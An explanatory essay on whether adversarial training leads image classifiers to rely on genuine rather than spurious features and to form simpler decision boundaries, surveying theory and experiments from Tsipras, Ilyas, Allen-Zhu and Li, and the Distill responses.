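# Whether adversarial robustness leads models to learn genuine features and simpler decision boundaries

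## What exactly is claimed, and what do the terms mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes the colour values of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights to reduce its errors on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, illustrate this with a single photograph and VGG-16, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They computed three different faint patterns, and adding any one of them to the photograph made VGG-16 mislabel it. A human viewer can hardly tell the altered pictures from the original.

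A model is adversarially robust when changes made to an input to cause a mistake, up to some agreed size, do not alter its answer. Engineers first wanted robustness for security, but many researchers now also expect it to change what a model learns. They expect a robust model to rely more on genuine features, the patterns that make something a member of its class, than a standard model trained on unchanged data. They also expect it to rely less on spurious features, which accompany the class in the training data without being part of it, such as the grass behind a cow, and to separate classes with simpler decision boundaries. Each of these three claims could be true without the others. For example, a model could learn more genuine features of cows and still use the grass, whether or not its decision boundary became simpler.

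### Norms and budgets

The perturbation δ is the list of changes to an image's colour values. Researchers usually measure its size with an ℓp norm, the p-th root of the sum of |δk|^p over all values k. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so it suits attacks that alter only a few pixels. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length. The ℓ∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel, but only slightly. The budget, ε, is the largest size of δ that an attacker may use.

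Benchmarks specify both the norm and the budget. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Digital images store colours in 256 levels, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets permit quite different attacks. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 colour values in an image by eight levels each, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker who uses the whole ℓ2 budget on one value can change it by 127 levels, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A model can therefore withstand one kind of attack and fail under the other, so calling a model "robust" means little without naming the norm and the budget.

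### Adversarial training

The standard way to obtain a robust model is adversarial training, in which the model practises on the worst perturbed version of each example that an attack can find. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and θ the weights. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label, and E is the average over the training examples. For each example, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible (the outer minimum).

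Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a typical recipe for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

1. Start from a random δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
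3. Move every value by a fixed step, 2/255, in the direction that increases the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters.
4. Wherever the total change to a value now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds, then update the weights on the attacked image.

Four steps in one direction move a value from its original level to the limit, and the remaining steps let the search change direction. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

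### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when testers attack each image with the strongest attack they tried. It is an average over images, with the worst case taken separately for each image.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that such an average does not show how a model performs on the images that are easiest to attack. They relabelled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all near a boundary between classes, with the runner-up class and trained models adversarially. For the planted images whose wrong label a model had learned, they then measured how often a change within 8/255 could restore the original label. With plain adversarial training, this attack succeeded on 91.10% of those images, while a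 conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary ones. With TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness, the first attack succeeded on 64.29% of the planted images, although the two models had almost the same robust accuracy (51.31% and 49.79%). Mislabelled images are an artificial hard case, since most of the training data conflicts with their labels. Still, the experiment shows that models with nearly equal robust accuracy can behave very differently near the boundary.

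Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. A stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one failed, so the measured figure is only an upper limit on the true one. Some training methods make it possible to prove, for individual images, that no change within the budget alters the answer. The share of images with such a proof is a lower limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with a common set of attacks named AutoAttack, lists both figures for one small CIFAR-10 network. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% under attack and 32.24% by proof, so the true figure lies in that narrow range, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The leading entries have only the figure from attacks.

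### Gradient masking

PGD and related attacks search for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss. If the loss around an image is flat, jagged or random, the gradient gives no useful direction and the attack fails, even when an adversarial example lies close by. This is called gradient masking, and an attack that doesn't rely on the gradient may still find the example.

A 2020 RobustBench entry shows how large the error can be. The defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the others to zero, which makes the output jump as the input changes. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack. Repeated runs of Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs and no gradients, together with one more gradient attack, reduced this to 7.40%. Four other published defences on the list have less than 2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

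Researchers look for gradient masking by comparing attacks. An attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot, and better than one who prepares the images on a different network. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, made both comparisons on a network of coupled oscillators trained without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network kept 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack made for randomised models. It kept 81.81% under Square Attack, which does not use gradients, as one would expect if the gradients were informative. But images prepared against an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered accuracy to 70.59%. Since an attack made without access to the model did more damage than one with full access, 76.63% cannot be the worst case. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower the figure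 further.

Tests of the three claims can go wrong if a model believed to be robust is not. For example, a study may find that such a model uses the same features as a standard model and wrongly conclude that robustness makes no difference.

### How robust the best models are

On CIFAR-10, a standard network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The adversarially trained network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. In April 2026 the top entry was a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

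One slightly higher result is missing from the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reports 44.07%, compared with a best known figure of 42.66% on RobustBench.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) quotes a still higher AutoAttack accuracy for CIFAR-10, 75.28%, as the record. This result comes from adding MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the original network.

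Most models that researchers call robust are much weaker than these. Bunzel found that the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard's ℓ∞ list average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. A typical "robust" model thus misclassifies nearly half of the attacked images, so it could still rely heavily on non-robust features.

An accuracy of 100% is not the right target either. In a small test with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also reach only about 90% on images attacked to fool their best model. In roughly a tenth of the cases, changing each colour value by up to eight levels had altered the tiny picture so much that the original label no longer fitted.

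### Three properties of a feature

A feature is any pattern in the input that helps to tell the classes apart. It belongs to the class if it still predicts the label when the setting changes, and it is non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can reverse it. People may or may not recognise it. Much of the confusion about robust models comes from conflating these three properties.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three definitions of a shortcut in use: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that is adversarially brittle. The first two bear on whether the feature belongs to the class. Brittleness is a separate property, because a spurious feature can also be robust. One example is Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten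 digits that the paper itself uses. The model must separate digits below five from the rest, and the digit's colour, red or green, tends to go with the answer, so colour is the shortcut. But to turn a bright red digit green, an attacker would have to change its colour values by up to 255 levels, far beyond any common perturbation budget.

A large background works the same way. If cows usually stand in meadows, a model can learn to answer "cow" whenever the lower half of a picture is green, and an attacker with eight levels per colour value cannot turn a bright meadow into sand. (A model may of course detect the meadow in some clumsy way that an attack can upset. The point is that a robust way of detecting it exists.)

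Fine fur texture is the reverse case, a genuine feature that is not robust. Suppose the light hairs in an animal's coat are four levels brighter than the average and the dark hairs four levels darker. An attack that changes each pixel value by eight levels can make every light hair dark and every dark hair light. This reverses the evidence from the texture, even though the coat is as much a part of the animal as its legs. Tsipras and colleagues use the same arithmetic in the model from which they derive a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

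| Pattern | Part of the class? | Reversible within 8/255? | Do people recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of a cow | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meadow behind the cow | No | No | Yes |
| Faint, fine texture of the coat | Yes | Yes | Only close up |
| Faint noise of the one camera that took all the cow pictures | No | Yes | No |

Of the three columns, adversarial training acts directly only on the one about reversibility. Its effect on the other two depends on the data. It pushes the model towards the outline, a genuine feature, over the camera noise, but it also pushes the model towards the meadow, a spurious feature, over the coat. The claims about genuine and spurious features are therefore as much about real datasets as about the training method, and definitions cannot settle them.

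The claim that robust models learn features people recognize also needs its own evidence. Tsipras and colleagues expected robust models to come closer to human vision because people also ignore small pixel changes, but two observers may ignore the same changes and still sort pictures by different patterns. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255, takes that position in its title.

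### What a "simple" boundary could be

A classifier divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted label changes. For CIFAR-10, this boundary is a surface in 3,072 dimensions, which is impossible to picture whole, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show flat slices through it. Near the same image, the boundary ranges from strongly curved to almost straight, depending on the directions of the slice. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary lies far from the image, which is why random noise fools a network much less easily than an attack does.

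Researchers use "simple" for at least four properties of such a surface:

- Low curvature near the data: the boundary bends slowly in the neighbourhood of real inputs.
- Few linear pieces: many networks consist of units that compute piecewise linear functions, so that their boundaries have flat facets, like a cut gem, and one can count the facets.
- Few separate regions: the inputs with a given label form one connected area, or a handful, and not a scatter of islands.
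- A short or small program: a brief formula, or a network with few weights, is enough to compute the boundary.

Measures of a boundary's simplicity can disagree even in two dimensions. A circle has a one-line formula and separates two regions, but it curves everywhere, and a polygon drawn inside a circle of radius 1 needs 23 sides to stay within 0.01 of it. A chessboard pattern also has a one-line rule (add the row and column numbers and check whether the sum is even), and its lines are straight, but it has 64 separate squares. Anyone who says that robust models have simpler boundaries has to specify which of these properties they mean and which standard model they are comparing against.

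The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary, and a model's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly with a margin larger than ε. A linear classifier answers according to the sign of the score w·x + b, and the margin in ℓ2 is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (1, 1), the score is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, the length of w is 5, and the margin is 0.4. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, so the margin is about 0.29. Lowering both coordinates by that amount brings the score to zero. Jung and Szyller use the same rule as an approximation for curved boundaries, replacing w with the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

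Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has all 3,072 weights equal to 1 and gives an image a score of 20. The weight vector w has length about 55.4, so the image's ℓ2 margin is 0.36, which is within the budget of 0.5. Its ℓ∞ margin is 20/3,072, or less than two colour levels, which is well within the budget of eight. Both standard attacks can therefore move the image across the boundary, even though the boundary is a single flat surface, as simple as a boundary can be in all four senses.

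## Why might resistance to attack push a model towards genuine features?

A classifier that adds up thousands of faint cues is easy to attack, because small changes to all the cues also add up. A classifier that relies on one strong cue doesn't have this weakness. The usual argument that adversarial training favours genuine features is based on this difference, which Tsipras and colleagues captured in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

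### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03y and reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁.

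An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can change each feature by up to 0.06, which is small compared with the random spread of 1 in each weak feature. Subtracting 0.06y from every weak feature moves each one's mean to −0.03y, where it would be for the opposite label. Averaging the weak features now gives the right label only 0.13% of the time. The same attack leaves x₁ at least 0.94 away from zero, so its sign doesn't change and its accuracy stays at 95%.

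Mixing the two kinds of feature does not avoid the problem. Consider any classifier with 99% clean accuracy. In 5% of clean inputs x₁ is wrong, and the classifier can be right there only by following the weak features against x₁. It can afford to fail on at most one of these five percentage points, so it follows the weak features in at least 80% of such conflicts. The attack creates the same kind of conflict in the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right, except that the weak features are now wrong. Nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time. It gets at most a fifth of these inputs right, or 19% of the total. (In the remaining 5%, every cue now points the wrong way.)

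Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this setting, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ can have a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. For example, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. More training data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the data distribution itself.

Adversarial training favours x₁. In a linear classifier, the worst attack within a budget ε lowers the score for the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.06, a weak feature with weight w adds 0.03w to the score on average and the attack removes 0.06w, so the best weight for it is zero. The strong feature, x₁, is right 95% of the time and wrong 5%, so it adds 0.9 times its weight on average and loses only 0.06 times its weight. As a rough rule, a feature is worth using against an attacker only if its average agreement with the label, E[y·xᵢ],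 is at least ε.

Tsipras and colleagues found this threshold in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens, with an attack budget of 0.2. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained a standard classifier on only the pixels most correlated with the label, it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. On this task, then, adversarial training selected features, but less effectively than choosing them directly by correlation.

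The model also predicts a loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues measured 92.20% for a standard network, 86.54% after adversarial training at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. But the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, also trained at 8/255, has higher clean accuracy than even that standard network, so most of the loss came from limited data and training rather than an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness in the photographs.

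### Replacing features or cleaning them

Two later theories describe data on which a robust classifier can be as accurate as a fragile one. On such data, models are fragile because gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, finds the fragile solution first.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) also contrast strong and weak features, but spread them over the patches of an image. Each patch contains noise plus either the robust or the non-robust pattern for the image's class. The robust pattern is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears, while the non-robust pattern is faint but appears in many, like the texture of its coat. A two-layer network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the responses.

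Early in training, how fast a filter learns a pattern depends on the cube of the pattern's strength, summed over the patches. Li and Li ran a simulation with one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so the network learns the non-robust pattern faster. Once it classifies the training images correctly, the loss is close to zero and the network learns little more, so the robust pattern stays mostly unused. Li and Li prove that, for patches with enough dimensions, standard training ends with nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

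Adversarial training starts the same way. The attack in their analysis takes a single step in proportion to the gradient, so it is tiny while the weights are small. As the network comes to depend on the non-robust pattern, the attack on that pattern grows. The simulation's budget of 1.2 is enough to erase a pattern of strength 1, but it leaves at least 0.8 of a pattern of strength 2. The network therefore stalls in learning the non-robust pattern but keeps learning the robust one, until it depends more on the robust one. In the simulation this switch came after about 150 passes through the data, when the network already had perfect clean accuracy but still had zero robust accuracy. Li and Li prove that adversarial training ends with nearly perfect robust accuracy, though only for two-layer networks and this one-step attack.

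They also looked for the effect in deep networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They made two altered versions of each dataset, one reproducing the internal activity of a standard network and the other that of an adversarially trained network. Networks with standard training were accurate mostly on the version from the standard network, and adversarial training shifted accuracy towards the other version. The result fits the theory, but the test cannot show whether robust features are genuine, because "robust feature" here means whatever an adversarially trained network responds to.

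*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives a different account, in which adversarial training mostly cleans the features a network already has. In their setup, each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns present. If the dictionary has 10,000 patterns, a typical input in their main example contains roughly 28.

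They prove that after standard training, many neurons respond to one pure pattern plus a faint mixture of all the others. Leaving constants aside, each of the others has about 0.3% of the main pattern's weight. An ordinary input contains so few patterns that the mixture hardly responds to it. A perturbation in the direction of the mixture contains all 10,000 patterns, and it can change the mixture's response about a hundred times (the square root of 10,000) as much as an ordinary input of the same length. Since many neurons carry a similar mixture, the effects add up in the output.

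The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all the patterns is such a direction. It would accumulate even in a network that started with pure patterns. Training on clean inputs doesn't remove the mixture, however many there are, because it raises the loss only on adversarial examples. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training then raises robust accuracy from nearly zero to nearly perfect while changing the weights by a vanishing fraction of their size.

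The two theories disagree about whether a robust network has different features or cleaner ones. As evidence for cleaning, Allen-Zhu and Li took a ResNet-34 that had finished standard training on CIFAR-10 and trained it adversarially. Its robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, its clean accuracy fell from over 80% to over 65%, and most neurons' weights stayed close to their earlier values. But small changes are more likely when starting from a trained network than from a random one. Their theory suggests that a network trained adversarially from the beginning would never learn the mixtures.

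### The argument from natural abstractions

Both theories assume that the data contain robust patterns worth learning. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the basis for a possible explanation of why such patterns exist and why different learners should find the same ones. He proposes that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. For example, a gear consists of a vast number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth hypothesizes that human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide variety of learners, including artificial ones, will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

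If "cow" is such a concept, a classifier that stops recognising a cow when the colours shift by eight levels has learned the concept imperfectly. Its version matches the real concept on ordinary pictures but differs elsewhere. Adversarial training searches for these differences and corrects them, so it should bring the classifier's version closer to the real concept.

Some evidence suggests that robust networks become more alike. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compares the internal responses of networks trained under different schemes. After standard training, their responses to attacked images differed greatly, especially in the higher layers. Adversarial training made these responses more similar, which the paper interprets as a shift towards a universal set of representations.

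An imperfect copy requires a definite original, though. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions* that the hypothesis needs the set of natural concepts to be roughly discrete. One learner might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but a third could track any weighted sum of the two. If all these sums were equally useful, concepts would blend into one another and no version would be the correct one. The paper also cites Charlie Steiner's related worry that there may be too many very similar natural concepts for the idea to be useful, and it describes the evidence for convergence as mixed. Different image networks often develop similar circuits, but in one set of experiments even networks with the same architecture and the same order of training data learned different representations.

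*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that learners converge but compares this to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar body shapes under similar pressures. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies. The essay's main example is a classifier by Fort and colleagues that receives each image at several resolutions at once. Attacks on this classifier change images in ways that people understand. For example, an attack that turns a cloud into a mountain adds a dark contour and reuses the white of the cloud as snow. On this view, human-like concepts depend on the network's design as well as on the images. Adversarial training is then another pressure, and it may make models converge on whatever features survive the attack, whether or not those features correspond to real categories.

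One reader of the essay objected that whether things form a cluster depends on the measure of distance. Colours that are close together under one coding system can be far apart under another. Another reader replied that research on natural abstractions uses information theory to avoid choosing a measure. Adversarial training must still choose one, since every norm is a measure of distance.

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, changing the attacker's constraint can reverse which features are robust, even when the data stay the same. An attacker limited to a total (ℓ1) change of 2 can turn x₁ from +1 to −1. The same total change shifts the average of the 10,000 weak features by at most 0.0002, which leaves the average's accuracy at about 99.86%. Training against this attacker would therefore lead a model to discard the strong feature and keep the weak ones.

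Convergence is also a poor sign that a feature is genuine, because learners converge on fragile features too. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes, an adversarial example made for one model often fools others, sometimes into the same wrong answer. Tsipras and colleagues would expect this, as would Allen-Zhu and Li, since the weak features and mixtures in their respective models come from the data rather than from chance in one training run. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues have proposed that such fragile features are real, predictive patterns in images.

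### The missing premise

The mathematics doesn't require the strong feature to be the genuine one. If x₁ is the outline of a cow and the weak features are camera noise, adversarial training keeps the outline. But the equations are the same when x₁ is the meadow behind the cow and the weak features are the texture of its coat, so training would then keep the meadow.

The difference appears when the setting changes and the spurious feature no longer has any connection with the label:

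| Strong feature | Weak features | Change of setting | Accuracy of the weak-feature average | Accuracy of the strong feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the cow | Noise of one camera | New camera | 50% | 95% |
| Meadow | Fine texture of the coat | Cows no more common in meadows than other animals | 99.87% | 50% |

Adding a strong genuine feature does not necessarily help. Suppose the picture contains both the meadow, which matches the label 95% of the time, and an outline that other objects often hide, which matches it 90% of the time. Both are too large for the attacker to reverse. If their errors are independent, the best robust classifier follows the meadow whenever the two disagree, so it gives the same answers as it would without the outline.

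The theories of network training have the same gap. In Li and Li's simulation, one could put the outline in one patch with strength 2, the meadow in ten patches with the same strength, and faint texture in the other five. The sums of cubes would be 8, 80 and 5. Their growth rule implies that under standard training the network would learn the meadow rather than the outline or the texture, and the meadow is too strong for the attack to erase. Li and Li exclude such cases by assuming that strong patterns are rare within an image. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, every pattern in the dictionary helps to determine the label, so there are no spurious patterns. If there were, purification could just as well turn a blurred meadow detector into a clean one.

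The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns which concepts a learner forms, so even a complete proof of it would not settle which concepts a network uses to classify an image. A meadow is as real a category as a cow, and many learners would presumably form a concept of it. A network that recognises meadows very well can still label an image "cow" because it contains a meadow.

The argument must therefore also assume that, in the training data, the patterns that survive the attack mostly belong to the class, and that where large spurious patterns also survive, the genuine ones predict the label better. This is plausible for faint spurious cues such as camera noise or compression artifacts. It is much less plausible for backgrounds, and only measurements on real photographs can show how much robust networks rely on them.

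More varied data would make the premise easier to satisfy, but the meadow would have to be almost useless as a cue for the attack to exclude it. If the meadow matches the label with probability p, its average agreement is 2p − 1, which exceeds a budget of 0.06 when p is above 0.53.

The other option is to change the attack. Tsipras and colleagues note that the permitted perturbations need not be defined by a norm, and that the right set depends on the domain. If the attacker could replace the background, the meadow would become a non-robust feature and adversarial training would push the model away from relying on it. But whoever designs such an attack must already know which part of the picture is the cow.

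## Are the features that attacks exploit errors, or real patterns that people do not see?

The theories above assume that attacks work because standard models rely on faint but real patterns that predict the class. Attacks might instead exploit errors in a particular network, places where its decision boundary runs close to an image for no reason in the data. If so, a robust model could use the same features as a standard model, with these errors fixed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued for the first explanation and tested it with two experiments on photographs.

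### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that over the data it has mean 0 and variance 1. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

- A ρ-useful feature, for some ρ > 0: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ. On average, the feature agrees with the label.
- A γ-robustly useful feature, for some γ > 0: E[min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. The feature still agrees with the label on average after the worst permitted change to each image.
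- A useful, non-robust feature: one that is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, the attack changes the usefulness of the scaled average of the weak features from 0.95 to −0.95, but lowers that of the strong feature only from 0.90 to 0.84. Standard training rewards usefulness alone, so it does not favor features that stay useful under attack.

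### Rebuilding the training images

In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images and left the training method alone:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, they recorded the activity in the network's last layer before the output. They treated this activity as the features the network uses.
3. They took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels, in 1,000 small steps, until it produced nearly the same activity.
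4. They gave the adjusted picture the label of the image whose activity it now matched.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures in the standard way and tested it on the original test images.

Because the starting picture was random, only the features of the robust network should predict the label, not whatever remains of that picture. The control experiment repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network.

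| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the images from the robust network gave some robustness, so fragility depends partly on the data. The control shows that rebuilding images does not by itself make a model robust. The control images still look like the random starting images, so most of their labels seem wrong to a person. Surprisingly, the network trained on them still classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

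However, later tests with other attacks found that training on rebuilt images gives less robustness than first measured. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured a robust accuracy of 12.37% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also affected other networks trained on the same images, so Crawford and colleagues conclude that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. The experiment therefore reduced these features but did not remove them.

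### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The second experiment is a more direct test of whether non-robust features predict the class:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network.
2. They chose a new label for each training image, either at random or by moving to the next class in the list, so that every deer became a "dog".
3. They perturbed the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network answer with the new label.
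4. They trained a second network from scratch on the perturbed images with their new labels.
5. They tested it on unchanged test images with the correct labels.

To a person, the photographs in this training set look mislabelled. But the second network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training with random labels and 43.7% after training with shifted ones. Guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

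The second network must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real images of the new class. If the perturbations had exploited only errors in the first network, learning to recognise those errors would not have helped the second network classify ordinary photographs.

Accuracy is lower with shifted labels, but the result is more convincing. Training pictures that visibly show a deer are labeled "dog", so a network that learned shapes would call every test deer a dog and get almost everything wrong. The second network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the second network gave the correct label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%. Perturbations from the robust network carried little non-robust information about the new class, and the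 second network learned the shapes.

The experiment shows that non-robust features are enough for moderate accuracy, but not how much an ordinary network, which reaches 95.3% on CIFAR-10, depends on them.

### The objections in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published other researchers' comments on this work. Ilyas and his co-authors replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

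*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that the second network may have learned partly from robust features, because an attack also moves these slightly towards the new class. With random labels, robust features start out unrelated to the label, so even a slight push creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the perturbed images, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. With shifted labels it reached only 6.81%, below chance, because the robust features still strongly indicate the original class, so the classifier learns to match them to the wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the shifted version for this reason.

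Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without perturbing any images. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, relabelled the training images with its predictions and kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, so the second partly copies it. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but note that what it copies must be useful. If the first network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because green backgrounds often go with frogs, the second can learn a link between green and frogs that also holds in the test images.

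This example also shows that a "useful" feature can be spurious. A green background counts as useful for recognizing frogs because the test images come from the same collection as the training images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attacks can exploit errors as well. He attacked a network f while ten other networks f₁, …, f₁₀, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, held the attack back. The attack looks for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

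L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where t is the target label and y the correct one. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten at the right one. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled f 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the attacks produced the target label in a freshly trained network. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. With PGD perturbations the second network gave the correct label for 23.7% of test images, but with his perturbations the figure was only 2.5%. The new perturbations contained nothing worth learning about the target class.

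He also constructed a task that has no non-robust features in any intuitive sense. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was still robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test image.

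Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claim that fixing bugs will not be enough, since useful non-robust features would remain. They also see support for their view in Nakkiran's examples, which do not transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on the images with shifted labels. The better a design learned from them, the more often adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of that design. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend, since networks also learn nothing useful from them.

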